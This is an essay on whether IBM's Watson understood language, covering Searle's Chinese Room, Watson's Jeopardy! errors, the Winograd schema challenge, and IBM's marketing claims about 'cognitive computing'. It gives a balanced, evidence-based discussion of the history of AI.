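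It also needed a way to acquire new frameworks, and Ferrucci proposed getting them from people. He imagined a program that reads a passage and can guess the next word but can't explain why the guess is right. It would ask a person for an explanation and reuse it when reading something else. He compared this to a student asking for help.

The obstacle was that a program learning only from examples would need many records of people reasoning well together, and Ferrucci doubted that enough existed. IBM had recently shown a system that used machine learning to generate arguments for debates, but he considered dialogue harder because the machine must pursue a goal while responding to whatever the person says. He planned to design the structure of a useful conversation by hand, build a tool that people would want to talk to, and let the system learn from the resulting conversations.

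Ferrucci gave no test results for this design in the interview, and he was describing the work of a company he ran. His account is good evidence of what he thought Watson lacked, but much weaker evidence that frameworks would supply it.

Elsewhere in the Lex Fridman Podcast, Ferrucci said he expected machines to become better than people at predicting many things, but to struggle with understanding people and communicating with them in deeper ways. Given enough data, he said, a machine could copy emotional reactions and generate language that sounds smart. He called such a machine a "super parrot" and thought it might still have no interpretation of its own words that would survive critical questioning. His prediction about fluent language came true within a few years, when ChatGPT appeared. His point about critical questioning is harder to settle, and he did not think it neatly separates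 machines from people. He described humans as both statistical language models and capable reasoners, and said an observer cannot always tell which is at work.

Ferrucci proposed testing whether a machine can teach. The machine would read on its own about a topic the user chose, then help the user understand it, point out where new information contradicts what it had learned before, and defend its conclusions. Ferrucci considered this more demanding than the Turing test, in which a machine only has to pass for a human in conversation. But he also saw a weakness in his test, because the result depends on how well the judges reason, and bad arguments can persuade large numbers of people.

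Goals and awareness played a much smaller part in his account. When people asked whether Watson was conscious, he used to ask what it was supposed to be conscious of. He said it would have been trivial to program Watson to answer questions about whether it was playing Jeopardy!. He thought it would be almost as easy to give a robot the goal of protecting its own power supply, and that people would stop taking this behaviour as a sign of intelligence if they knew how simple the code was. He was certain that Watson had no fear of death, but he did not think it needed such a fear to understand language.

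Fridman also asked him when society would have artificial general intelligence. Ferrucci was explicit that Watson had not been built to understand language, but he did not think general intelligence was several hundred years away. He thought it was probably closer to 20 years away than 10, though he stressed that he was guessing and that much depended on investment. He worried about giving machines too much control over things that can hurt people, because hackers could take over a network of driverless cars and algorithms could manipulate public opinion on a large scale. Neither danger requires general intelligence.

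He has continued to work on explainable systems. In December 2024, he became managing director of the Institute for Advanced Enterprise AI, a non-profit that aims to help business leaders with reliable AI that can explain its results.

### What a collaborator would need

Ken Forbus, Larry Birnbaum and Doug Downey, three computer scientists at Northwestern University who had not built Watson, made a more systematic list in October 2012. In the university's *View from the Intersection*, they called Watson's performance revolutionary and identified its task as fact-based question answering, which means selecting an answer by retrieving facts or combining them in straightforward ways. They wanted to turn such software from a tool into a collaborator, and they saw four problems to solve first. The last column of the table below relates each problem to the meanings of "the gap" set out earlier.

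| Problem | What Watson did | What a collaborator would do | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper reading | skimmed texts for facts | build a coherent model of a subject and keep it up to date | meaning |
| Richer interaction | took in questions only | ask for clarification, discuss hypothetical cases, understand sketches and gestures | range |
| Reasoning at scale | retrieved facts and sometimes combined them | draw subtle conclusions from long arguments or large numbers of facts | range and meaning |
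| Self-guided learning | relied on experts to tune its algorithms and reading matter | notice what it does not know and adapt to new tasks | learning |

The entry on reasoning covers four skills. A collaborator should be able to deduce that a pregnant character in a story is not male. If the text doesn't make clear which of two women is pregnant, the collaborator should use statistics to favour the one who is 20 over the one who is 80. When a scientist suddenly stops publishing, it should look for plausible explanations, such as a move to another institution, an administrative post or classified research. Finally, it should reason by analogy, as political analysts do when they compare a new crisis with an old one. Watson had the statistical methods and a little of the deduction. According to Forbus and his colleagues, it lacked the ability to combine all of these skills to fit new material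 into an existing body of knowledge, and to reject an accepted belief when the evidence against it becomes strong enough.

Watson did learn from the answers already revealed in a category, so their statement that it answered each question independently is slightly too harsh. But this is still far short of a conversation, in which both sides build up shared knowledge and either can ask what the other meant.

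The four problems are both observations about Watson and a research agenda. Forbus and his colleagues called them hard scientific problems and gave no date for solving them. Their only firm forecast was that many organisations would build Watson-like systems, despite the massive hardware the original needed. They expected this because, within a few years of Deep Blue, chess programs on ordinary computers had come close to its level of play.

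Murray Campbell, whom IBM had recruited in 1989 to help develop Deep Blue, was also mainly concerned with conversation. He was not one of Watson's builders, but by 2016 he was a senior manager in IBM's Cognitive Computing division and regularly collaborated with the Watson team. In an interview with Eadicicco (2016), in *IBM Researcher*, he pointed out that people hardly ever walk into an office and ask a complete, unambiguous question, so the listener has to ask about what they left out. A conversation can develop in too many ways for programmers to script, so he thought that a machine would have to learn how to hold one over time. Jeopardy! writers, by contrast, make sure that each clue contains enough information for exactly one answer, and nobody may ask them what they meant.

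Campbell's second concern was uncertainty. In chess and Go, all the relevant information is on the board, but most real decisions have to be made with some information missing and some unreliable. Watson's confidence scores were some progress on this, but it did not have to judge whether a clue was true. A doctor has to decide how far to trust a patient's account, and may have no time to read everything that bears on the case. Campbell wanted a machine to search that material, compare the patient with others, and leave the decision to the doctor. As a step towards such problems, he suggested video games, which combine visual input with a large choice of actions and often some language.

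Campbell thought that fears of AI were overblown. In his remarks on common sense, he predicted that AI systems would have gaps in their knowledge "for many years to come". He said the practical solution was to pair them with humans, who have general intelligence and common sense. That approach also suited IBM commercially, because the company presented Watson as a way to make jobs easier rather than to eliminate them. Campbell didn't say how many years he meant, and his prediction covered AI in general, so only the performance of later systems can test it.

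## Did Watson understand the clues?

Ferrucci's team did not try to make Watson understand language, and the philosopher John Searle argued that no program could have made it do so. Searle made the argument in a February 2011 Wall Street Journal column, "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'", and Warthen reprinted its main passages in *Just FYI*. Watson kept track of the scores and used them to decide how much to bet, but Searle claimed that these numbers, like all the other symbols it handled, meant nothing to it.

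Searle's objection would apply even to a Watson that never got a clue wrong. Other critics based their objections on the mistakes Watson made on television, which a better program could have avoided.

### The Chinese Room

The column repeats a thought experiment that Searle first published in 1980. He imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese, and the rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. People outside pass in symbols that, unknown to him, are questions, and he follows the rules to pass back symbols that answer them. With a good enough rule book, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. He is doing what a computer does, and the rule book is the program. Searle argues that if following the program doesn't teach him Chinese, it can't make a computer understand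 Chinese either, because the computer has nothing that he lacks.

Searle's original target, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), was also a program that answered questions. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written software that could read short stories about restaurants. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer that he did not. The answer isn't in the story, so the program relied on a description of what normally happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI held that it literally understood the story.

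Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument as three premises and a conclusion, which in simpler words are:

1. A computer program consists of rules for manipulating symbols according to their form (syntax).
2. Human minds have contents, so a thought can be about something, such as an election (semantics).
3. Manipulating symbols is not enough by itself to produce such contents.
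4. Therefore, running a program is not enough by itself to produce a mind.

The room is meant to support the third premise. Applied to Watson, the argument would be that a patient person with a rule book could carry out every step of DeepQA by hand on clues in a language she didn't know. She could compare the positions of two symbols in a sentence, multiply the scores by their weights, and arrive at the symbol for Nixon without knowing that it names a man or that anyone had pardoned him.

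Searle considered the brain a biological machine that thinks, and he left open whether someone could build a thinking machine out of other materials. Such a machine would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's, and he thought a program could not supply them. A program is an abstract set of rules that could run on almost anything, even beer cans strung together with wires and powered by windmills. He also pointed out that a computer simulation of a stomach does not digest pizza, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of thinking to think.

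### Two replies to Searle

Supporters of the most common reply agree that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese. But they point out that he is only one part of a system, which also includes the rule book, the boxes of symbols and his notes, and they attribute the understanding to the whole system. By the same reasoning, Watson could know what a pardon is even if none of its scorers did, just as Jennings knows although no single neuron in his brain does.

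Searle answered this systems reply by changing the story so that the man memorises the rule book and all the symbols and does the calculations in his head. The man now contains the entire system, but he still doesn't know that one of the symbols means "hamburger".

Several philosophers think this answer fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports that David Cole and Ned Block compared the man who has memorised the rules to a case of multiple personality. One person in his head speaks only English and the other only Chinese, so the first can't tell us what the second understands. Cole also imagined someone outside the room asking, in Chinese, "What did you have for breakfast?" The answer would not describe Searle's breakfast or draw on his memories and opinions, so if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it must be someone other than Searle.

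Searle objected to an early version of this idea. He argued that the supposed Chinese speaker knows only which squiggle follows which, and that the only reason to believe in such a speaker is the quality of the answers. The two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough evidence of understanding. Searle is right that the systems reply gives no independent reason to think that the system understands. But his evidence is what the man in the room notices, which can't rule out understanding that the man has no access to.

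The 1990 article has another argument for the third premise, which does not rely on what the man notices. The same manipulations could stand for Chinese sentences, chess moves or stock market predictions. Searle concluded that nothing in the symbols gives them one meaning rather than another. Some critics accept this and propose connecting the computer to the world through cameras and mechanical arms, so that its symbol for hamburgers has some relation to actual hamburgers. On this view, called the robot reply, Searle was right about Watson because it had only text to work with.

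According to the behavioural reply, also called the other-minds reply, we can't observe other people's understanding directly, so we infer it from what they say and do. It therefore seems inconsistent to refuse the same inference to a machine that behaves the same way. Alan Turing took a similar position when he proposed his test.

Searle replied that the room is a counterexample. The man inside answers questions in both English and Chinese, and people outside find the answers equally good, but he understands only the English ones. Searle blamed the appeal of the Turing test on behaviourism, an older school of psychology that studied only what an observer can see. The counterexample will not persuade someone who accepts the systems reply and thinks the room contains two speakers who both understand.

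The behavioural reply is also a weaker defence of Watson than of the imaginary room. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's in every respect, while Watson could not hold a conversation. Someone who judges understanding purely by behaviour would therefore have to consider Watson's mistakes.

Searle's Chinese room argument applies to every program. In 1990, he extended it to neural networks by replacing the man in the room with a gym full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of one artificial neuron. An ordinary computer can compute, one step at a time, any function that such a network can, so he saw no relevant difference between them. In his view, an adding machine, a chess program and Watson all understand nothing, and the same would be true of a program that could explain at length why Ford pardoned Nixon. The argument therefore gives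 no reason to think that answering questions is further from human intelligence than any other task.

Searle's argument includes no prediction about what programs will be able to do. He had no objection to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. He even agreed with AI researchers who complained that their critics kept picking some human ability and then dismissing it once a program could imitate it. But he thought that no imitation, however good, would count as understanding.

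### Three mistakes and what caused them

The day after the match ended, The New Atlantis (2011) collected more than a dozen of Watson's mistakes and near misses. It concluded that Watson could not process language in a very sophisticated way and often seemed "completely thoughtless" when it stumbled. Some of these mistakes may have simpler causes. If changing one scorer would have prevented a mistake and others like it, the mistake shows only that the scorer was weak. A lack of understanding is a better explanation if the clue depended on general knowledge of the world that no part of Watson was designed to use.

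Watson's most famous mistake came in Final Jeopardy of the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle of that war. Both human players correctly answered Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway. Watson answered "Toronto", followed by several question marks.

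Watson's confidence in Toronto was only 14 percent, with Chicago second at 11 percent, so it had correctly rated its answer as probably wrong. On an ordinary clue it would not have buzzed in, but Final Jeopardy requires every contestant to answer.

Watson probably chose Toronto because of the way it treated categories. A reader relayed IBM's explanation in a comment on the New Atlantis article. A category called "U.S. Cities" could include a clue whose answer is not a U.S. city, such as one about a river near New York, so Watson used the category as a hint and not as a requirement. The clue referred to the answer only as "its", which gave Watson no answer type to check. According to the same reader, IBM claimed that Watson answered correctly when the clue included the words "This US city's". Final Jeopardy also has only one clue, so Watson could not learn from earlier answers what kind of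 answer the category required.

If this second-hand account is accurate, the mistake mainly shows a weak scorer, because moving two words from the category to the clue was enough to correct it. The writer of the article replied that a Final Jeopardy category with this name clearly does restrict the answer, and that Watson probably could not have worked this out from context. The criticism is fair but concerns one convention of the quiz. The clue was also hard because few texts are likely to describe Chicago as the city with airports named after a war hero and a battle, so Watson had to find the names of the airports first and then the origin of each name.

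The second mistake is harder to explain away. The clue was about the "anatomical oddity" of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won gold on the parallel bars in 1904. Jennings guessed that Eyser was missing a hand. Watson then answered "leg", which was wrong because the oddity was that he was missing a leg. A person who said "leg" after Jennings's guess might have meant "No, he was missing a leg." Watson's answer can't have been short for this, because Watson did not receive the other players' answers.

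After the first broadcast, Henry Lieberman, an AI researcher at the MIT Media Laboratory, discussed this answer in *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2* (2011). He reported that Ferrucci blamed the word "oddity". To know what is odd about a gymnast, you have to know what is normal for one, and people rarely write down that gymnasts have two legs. Lieberman added that Watson could not tell whether someone had written a sentence in its texts simply because it was true or because it was surprising.

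DeepQA's reliance on short candidate answers also contributed to the mistake, since "leg" is closely connected with both Eyser and anatomy. The right answer describes a condition, so Watson would have needed to extract or compose the phrase "missing a leg". IBM's programmers could have written a rule for missing body parts, but it would not have helped with an odd building or an odd will. A general solution would require knowledge of what is normal for buildings, wills and everything else clues may cover. The mistake is therefore evidence that Watson's grasp of meaning, in the behavioural sense, was limited.

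The third mistake occurred in a category called "Name the Decade". The clue mentioned the life sentence of the Nazi war criminal Klaus Barbie and the first use of DNA to convict a criminal. The answer is the 1980s, but none of Watson's top three candidates was a decade. On another clue in the category, about the first modern crossword puzzle and the introduction of Oreo cookies, Watson did name a decade, but the wrong one ("1920s").

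Watson could therefore produce the right kind of answer for this category, but not reliably. The likely cause is the same as for Toronto. Both clues described events, and only the category indicated what kind of answer was needed, but Watson gave the category too little weight. A rule that turned the titles of such categories into answer types would have prevented the mistake. A person who reads "Name the Decade" needs no such rule, but Watson could still connect events with dates, so this difference only shows that it did not read the title as an instruction.

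The "1920s" answer also repeated a mistake by Jennings, who had just said "the twenties". Many viewers found this especially stupid. The New Atlantis classes it as an error of "worldly logic", along with Watson's listing of Steve Wynn and Stephen A. Wynn as separate answers, but the two errors have different causes. Watson repeated Jennings's mistake because IBM had not given it the other players' answers, and it listed Wynn twice because the part of the software that should have merged the names failed to match them.

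Jennings also got the gymnast and crossword clues wrong, so mistakes alone can't show that a player doesn't understand. His wrong answers were at least of the right kind, a missing body part and a decade, but Watson's were sometimes of a kind that no attentive person would have offered. Watson's best candidate for the proverb about where the heart is, in the category "Computer Keys", was "Home Is Where the Heart Is", although it did not buzz. Even such an error is evidence about only one part of Watson's ability, because Watson matched answers to types as a separate task and could fail at it while the rest of the system worked well.

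### Would a bigger Watson have been more humanlike?

Schank, whose restaurant program had been Searle's first target, was by then an emeritus professor at Northwestern University. He was as dismissive of Watson as Searle was, and has also accused IBM of fraud in marketing it. In his essay for Edge's *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, he argued that "thinking and searching text are not the same thing," using the Eyser clue as his main example. Watson could connect "anatomical" with parts of the body, he wrote, but it did not know what an oddity was and would not have found it strange for a gymnast to have one leg.

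Schank then asked what Watson would do with a different question, such as why a disabled person would compete in the Olympics. He thought intelligence requires knowing why things happen, what emotions they cause and what their consequences might be. In his view, Watson could know none of this, so it would not even have understood the question.

Some details in his essay are wrong. He wrote that Watson depended on Google, but it had no web access during the game. He also described its method as keyword search, which could not have told Ford from Nixon in the clue about the pardon. His question about the Olympics is still a good one, because answering it requires an explanation of someone's motives, which DeepQA could not compose.

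Schank and Searle both concluded that Watson did not understand the clues, but for nearly opposite reasons. Schank distinguished AI that copies how people think from AI that uses fast statistical computing, and he complained that Watson was the second kind. In the 1970s his group had claimed that its own program understood stories. He was more modest about a later program that finds a relevant story for someone trying to do a task. People had to index the stories by their meaning, and he admitted that the computer "doesn't know what it is saying". But he was describing the limits of existing programs, while Searle thought that no program could ever understand.

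Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, told Keany that "even if Watson were scaled up, it wouldn't be humanlike in its intelligence." Keany added that clever algorithms might help a computer detect humour, but that it still would not get the joke. Mitchell's claim fits what is known about Watson's architecture. More processors would have made Watson faster, and more text would have given it more candidates and evidence, but neither would have given it a way to ask a question, set itself a new task or compose an explanation. Her claim is only about enlarging Watson, so it doesn't establish what a larger system of a different design would do.

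Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT, found Watson impressive but wasn't sure what to conclude from it. In a discussion on his blog, Aaronson (2011) reported that colleagues suspected IBM had built a highly optimised Jeopardy! machine from the beginning, rather than a general question-answering system that it later applied to the game. He also thought the buzzers exaggerated the difference between Watson and the humans, and suggested delaying Watson's buzzer by a tenth of a second.

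Asked whether the match had changed his pessimistic view of human-like AI, Aaronson joked that he had lowered his estimate from about 5,000 years to about 4,000, and that he had made up both figures. Jeopardy! is less formal than chess, and ordinary conversation is much less formal still. More seriously, Aaronson asked how many steps the size of the one from chess to Jeopardy! it would take to get from Jeopardy! to the Turing test. He suggested 100 or 1,000, but had no way to tell which was closer.

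### The case for Watson as a real step

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, was much more enthusiastic. Goertzel (2011), in *Watson*, quotes him as arguing that the ability to think in hierarchies sets humans apart. People combine symbols to form an idea, represent the idea with a new symbol, and use this symbol in a larger structure. Language also works this way, with phrases inside other phrases. Search engines do things no human can, but they don't deal with this structure. Kurzweil saw Watson as "a stunning example" of computers beginning to acquire an ability that had seemed uniquely human.

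Some details of DeepQA support Kurzweil. Watson could answer an inner question first and use the result to answer an outer one, as with the clue about the northernmost of four countries, and its logical forms captured more than word counts would. In this respect, Kurzweil described Watson more accurately than Schank did.

But Kurzweil's description covers two abilities, analysing a structure that someone else has written and forming a new idea to build on, and Watson showed only the first. It did not invent a concept while working on one clue and use it again on the next. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, made a similar objection. He described Watson as matching the text of a question against large amounts of text that might contain the answer. He wrote that an architecture like Watson's "barely scratches the surface", because human intelligence also includes abstract thought without words,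 learning habits and procedures, imagining sights and sounds, and having ideas only loosely related to anything one has read.

Goertzel wrote that he felt excitement and some pride in his field when he watched the match. Watson had beaten people at a quiz designed by people for people, under their rules. He judged it much closer to "a supercharged search engine" than to a prototype of a robot overlord. He was confident that within ten years Watson's descendants would be able to play the quiz without stupid mistakes. He also expected the technologies behind Watson to play some part when machines with human-level intelligence eventually appeared. This is a moderate and plausible position, because a component can be useful in a general system without being anywhere near general itself.

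Aaronson wrote that it would be great news for AI if nobody could have built Watson ten years earlier. That would suggest that computers had handled language poorly mainly because they were too slow and had too little memory, rather than because researchers didn't understand how the brain is organised. Faster computers would then bring further progress without a scientific breakthrough.

His readers disagreed about whether the condition was true. One noted that Watson's hardware could reportedly perform 80 trillion calculations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of November 2000 could perform 4.9 trillion. Another couldn't see why Watson needed so much computing power and thought Wikipedia was the crucial change. IBM's results suggest that neither was sufficient, since Wikipedia already existed when PIQUANT did badly on Jeopardy! clues, and the team then spent years improving its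 methods. Computing power mattered because Watson had to answer within seconds, but the match was weak evidence that more of it would be enough.

### A test that was supposed to require understanding

These disagreements persisted partly because Jeopardy! rewards both knowledge and the ability to find things in text, and the final score doesn't separate them. In 2012, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test that was meant to do so. He called it the Winograd schema challenge, after Terry Winograd, who had published the first example forty years earlier:

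- "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they *feared* violence."
- the same sentence with *advocated* in place of *feared*.

In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," "they" refers to the councilmen, because people who fear violence have a reason to forbid a demonstration. If "feared" is changed to "advocated," "they" refers to the demonstrators, because a council has a reason to refuse a permit to people who call for violence. Most readers see this immediately.

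A system like Watson would have trouble with this pair. The sentences differ in only one word, so a search would return many of the same passages for both. They also have the same grammatical structure, so comparing logical forms would not help the way it did with Ford and Nixon. Telling them apart requires knowledge of councils, demonstrations and permits.

Levesque excluded schemas that a program could solve without considering the situation. In one rejected example, women stop taking pills because they are either "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". Pills are never pregnant and women are never carcinogenic, so a program can tell what "they" refers to from that word alone. A good schema has to use words that could describe either thing the pronoun could refer to.

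For several years, the test worked as intended. Nuance Communications, a speech software company, offered $25,000 for a program that scored above 90 percent, just below the human range of 92 to 96 percent. Four teams entered the first contest in July 2016. The first round used similar pronoun problems from literature. The best entry got 58 percent right, so nobody reached the second round. The organisers cancelled the 2018 contest because too few people wanted to take part.

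Language models, which learn by predicting text, then improved quickly. In June 2018, a combination of several models scored 63.7 percent on the standard set of 273 schemas. A year later, a model called BERT reached 90.1 percent after extra training on similar problems. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 88.3 percent without any such training, so practice on this type of question can't fully explain the improvement. However, a collection of the schemas had been on the web for years, so the web text used to train a model may have included some of them.

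Researchers did not conclude that the models had acquired human common sense. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues, who reported the 90.1 percent, suspected that models were exploiting accidental patterns in the wording. They built a harder set of about 44,000 problems, called WinoGrande, and filtered out those that could be solved using such patterns. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2023 review, accepted that programs had beaten the original test but did not consider the problem of common sense solved. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped write the review, had proposed the test with Levesque eleven years before.

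Their caution is reasonable, because the test depended on an assumption about how a program might cheat. Levesque had ruled out solutions based on simple word associations within a schema, but not a program that had absorbed so much text about councils and demonstrations that it could predict the right reading. Such a program might understand the sentence, or it might only have a better substitute for understanding. This is the same question as in Searle's Chinese Room, and a higher score can't settle it for someone who agrees with him.

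## What did IBM claim for Watson in business?

While philosophers and computer scientists argued over whether Watson understood anything, IBM advertised its Watson products to potential customers as able to understand, reason and learn. The company called the products and research it sold under the Watson brand "cognitive computing". When it addressed the US government, IBM put more emphasis on helping people with particular tasks.

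### Advertising a machine that thinks

IBM was making broad promises even before the televised match. AI researcher Andrew Ng's letter *AGI Progress Report* quotes a 2011 IBM video promoting the match. In it, IBM said it had always been hard to create computers that operate "at anything like the level of a human mind", then promised a system that people could apply to "all sorts of applications in the world".

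Taken literally, this does not say that Watson had reached human level, although a viewer could easily think it does. The second promise was more specific because it was about transfer. IBM had little evidence for it beyond DeepQA's results on other short factual questions.

Big Think's *Watson Really a Fool*, written the week after the match, noted that Watson's builders avoided claiming that it simulated human thought. It complained that the people in charge of the hype were much less careful.

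The best-known advertisement appeared in October 2015 and starred Bob Dylan. According to the transcript in Aleteia (2015), Watson tells Dylan that it has read all his lyrics to improve its language skills and can read 800 million pages per second. It says his major themes are time passing and love fading, and Dylan replies, "That sounds about right." Watson then tries to sing, and Dylan walks out. The advertisement ends with the line "IBM Watson thinks with us to outthink the limits of creativity."

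Other advertisements in the series reunited Watson with Ken Jennings and showed it with an actress playing a cancer survivor. Ann Rubin, the IBM vice president responsible for them, told Adweek that they were more than a campaign and expressed a point of view that IBM also used in its marketing, internal communications and dealings with sellers. It is therefore reasonable to treat them as statements of the company's position. Rubin also said that customers could "outthink cancer, outthink risk, outthink doubt", in remarks that Roger Schank reprinted in *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI* (2015), on his blog Education Outrage.

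IBM and its advertising agency, Ogilvy & Mather, were more explicit when they entered the campaign for an award at Cannes Lions (2016), an advertising festival. They wrote that cognitive systems have "human" characteristics (their quotation marks) and can therefore understand, reason and learn from data they have not seen before. They also wrote that they gave Watson the lyrics of more than 300 Dylan songs, and that its analysis suggested his persona had become more rebellious with age. Their entry does not mention love fading, so a scriptwriter may have contributed more to that line in the advertisement than the software did.

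IBM's website went further, claiming that Watson "is built to mirror the same learning process that we have", in which people observe, interpret, evaluate and decide, as Ultimate Classic Rock quoted it at the time. Those four steps are so general that almost any decision procedure would fit them. The claim is wrong about how IBM built the quiz machine. An interviewee in Scientific American said the team paid little attention to the brain and that any parallels were superficial.

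### What executives could read in the details

*Your cognitive future*, published by the IBM Institute for Business Value in January 2015, gave business customers a longer explanation. It said that the new era of computing was "about thinking itself" and printed a dictionary definition of "cognitive" that refers to conscious mental activities. It compared IBM's systems to the human brain because, it said, they begin to build models of themselves and of the world. It also called the systems' decisions "bias free".

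IBM explained "reasoning" as the way these systems "demonstrate insights that are very similar to those of humans." This definition depends only on a system's output, so a program that finds a useful sentence in a medical journal could meet it without drawing any conclusion of its own.

The descriptions of actual systems were more modest. Most of the systems worked with text and responded only when a person asked something. They relied on human experts for training and usually offered options for a person to choose from. IBM claimed that its systems could already "engage in deep dialogue with humans", but a few sentences later it listed free-form dialogue and reasoning among the abilities of future systems.

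One customer was USAA, which provides banking and insurance to members of the US armed forces and their families. It used Watson to answer questions about leaving the military, such as whether a reservist can collect veterans' compensation. The team started with 2,000 questions and spent more than six months training the system, which also analysed over 3,000 specialised documents. This is a useful product and a good example of narrow AI, because winning Jeopardy! had not prepared Watson to advise departing soldiers, and people had to train it for that task.

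Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine used another Watson system to analyse 70,000 articles about p53, a protein related to many cancers, and predict which other proteins turn its activity on or off. IBM wrote that the system was trained to "think" like a human research expert; the quotation marks are again IBM's. USAA's system and Baylor's both searched specialised text, but neither could do the other's task.

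IBM also told executives to set realistic expectations, warning that inflated ones could lead to a third "AI winter", a period when funding and interest dry up. IBM therefore understood the danger of overselling AI when it published these claims, nine months before it launched the Dylan campaign.

### Kelly's paper and its measure of success

John Kelly, the senior vice president in charge of IBM Research and the Watson business, gave the fullest account of the term "cognitive computing" in *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*. He defined it as "systems that learn at scale, reason with purpose, and naturally interact with humans." The Computing Research Association published a version for its members.

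Kelly wanted to distinguish this from artificial intelligence, which he thought Hollywood and the media had misrepresented. Others at IBM made the same distinction. WPSU (2015) introduced its interview with Guruduth Banavar, who led the development of the new systems, by telling readers not to call them artificial intelligence.

According to Kelly, none of this involved "either sentience or autonomy" in machines. He argued that success should be measured by practical results, such as return on investment, new market opportunities, cured diseases and saved lives, rather than by the Turing test or the imitation of human behaviour.

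This is a sensible standard for a product, and a better one than whether the machine resembles a person. But some of the measures on Kelly's list are much harder to meet than others. An automated help desk that costs less than the human one it replaced gives a return on investment, but that is hardly evidence that the same technology will cure a disease. Kelly nevertheless called cognitive computing "our best—perhaps our only—chance" to help with problems such as cancer and climate change. He supported this with examples of use, including by oncologists who were still testing the systems, but gave no test results.

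Kelly also wrote that since the quiz, Watson had "developed understanding, reasoning, and learning that go far beyond deciphering information." He reserved self-directed goals, common sense and ethical values for people. He therefore accepted one of the four things that people may mean by "the gap", the lack of goals and awareness, and claimed that Watson had made great progress on learning and meaning. His position on common sense is awkward, because it is hard to see how a system without it could understand sentences like the clue about the gymnast's missing leg.

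### Augmentation in Washington

In 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for public comments on the future of AI. The official collection, *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), contains only a short note from Banavar with a link to IBM's essay. WRAL TechWire printed the essay's closing section.

IBM argued that AI augments human intelligence and works in partnership with people. It said it was building "task-specific or domain-specific AI tools" for particular industries and professions. It admitted that cognitive systems were "still very hard" to build, because research questions remained open and data and skills were missing. It said these systems would develop gradually from tools into assistants, and later into collaborators, coaches and mediators. IBM also told the government that AI would move jobs without replacing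 them, and that the risks people had identified were "often overstated" and manageable.

Banavar (2016) summarised the reply in an August post for IBM's blog, *Charting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He was less restrained about the benefits and wrote that AI was augmenting human intelligence "in every field". He expected it to help professionals defeat cancer and reverse climate change. But he said that a deep understanding of fields such as medicine, engineering and law still posed particularly difficult problems.

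On 12 December 2017, Dario Gil, IBM's vice president for AI and quantum computing, told a Senate subcommittee on technology that IBM built practical applications to "assist people with well-defined tasks" (Gil, 2017, *Testimony of Dario Gil*). He added that such systems should not replace human judgement, and that doctors who use them may need explanations of their recommendations.

Some of the tasks Gil described were simple. The flower seller 1-800-Flowers used Watson for an online assistant that asked who a gift was for and suggested a suitable one. The tax preparers at H&R Block used it to find deductions. Gil still described the H&R Block system with verbs from the advertisements, saying it could "understand context" and "interpret intent".

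### Differences of emphasis and real conflicts

The table compares what IBM told each audience.

| Audience | What the system does | What remains for people or for research |
|---|---|---|
| Television viewers, 2015 | reads, thinks, outthinks | love, which Watson "has never known" |
| Business executives, 2015 | understands, reasons, learns, decides without bias | most of the training and usually the final choice |
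| Readers of Kelly's paper | understands, reasons, learns | goals, common sense, ethical values |
| The White House, 2016 | helps people process information and decide | deep understanding of professional fields |
| The Senate, 2017 | assists, suggests, alerts, understands context | judgement |

Most of these statements can be true together. A pocket calculator is much better at arithmetic than its owner and still only assists, so "outthink" and "augment" are compatible. A system could also lack sentience and still understand language in the behavioural sense. IBM emphasised Watson's power when it wanted customers, and its role as an assistant when officials were asking about jobs and safety.

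IBM did contradict itself on bias. In 2015 it told executives that its systems made decisions without bias. Nearly three years later, Gil told the Senate that training data, algorithms and the people who interpret the results can all introduce bias. IBM may have learned more about the problem in that time, but its earlier claim was still unjustified, because human experts trained the systems and could pass on their own mistakes.

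Kelly wrote that cognitive systems learn from their experiences and interactions with people instead of needing explicit programming, but IBM also told executives that the process depended on experts and could take a lot of labour. Technically both statements can be correct, since fitting a model to examples prepared by experts is a form of learning. Still, a manager who expected Watson to pick up the job like a new employee would have been surprised by USAA's six months.

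Gil also said that IBM had designed Watson "from the beginning" to work with human experts. But Ferrucci's team designed the first Watson to beat two people without any help. Gil's claim makes more sense if "Watson" means the later products, and by 2017 IBM used the name for both.

### What the critics objected to

Schank found the Dylan advertisement funny and infuriating. "Watson is a fraud," he wrote in November 2015. He conceded that the software could process words and that some people might find this valuable, but he argued that the advertising was fraudulent because it presented counting words as thought.

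Schank argued that anyone who remembers the 1960s knows Dylan as a protest singer. "The Times They Are a-Changin'" belongs to the folk protest and civil rights movements, but its lyrics never mention civil rights or Vietnam. A program that only counts the words in the songs would miss the connection. In Schank's second example, someone worries about a friend who is buying a lot of sleeping pills. A listener immediately thinks of suicide, although nobody has used the word.

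Schank's argument about background knowledge is sound, but the Dylan example supports it less than he thought. He was judging a line in a commercial and had not tested the software. "Time passes" is also a reasonable summary of a song about changing times, and Watson could probably have found the word "protest" if IBM had given it articles about Dylan as well as his lyrics. Schank's sleeping pills example is a much better test.

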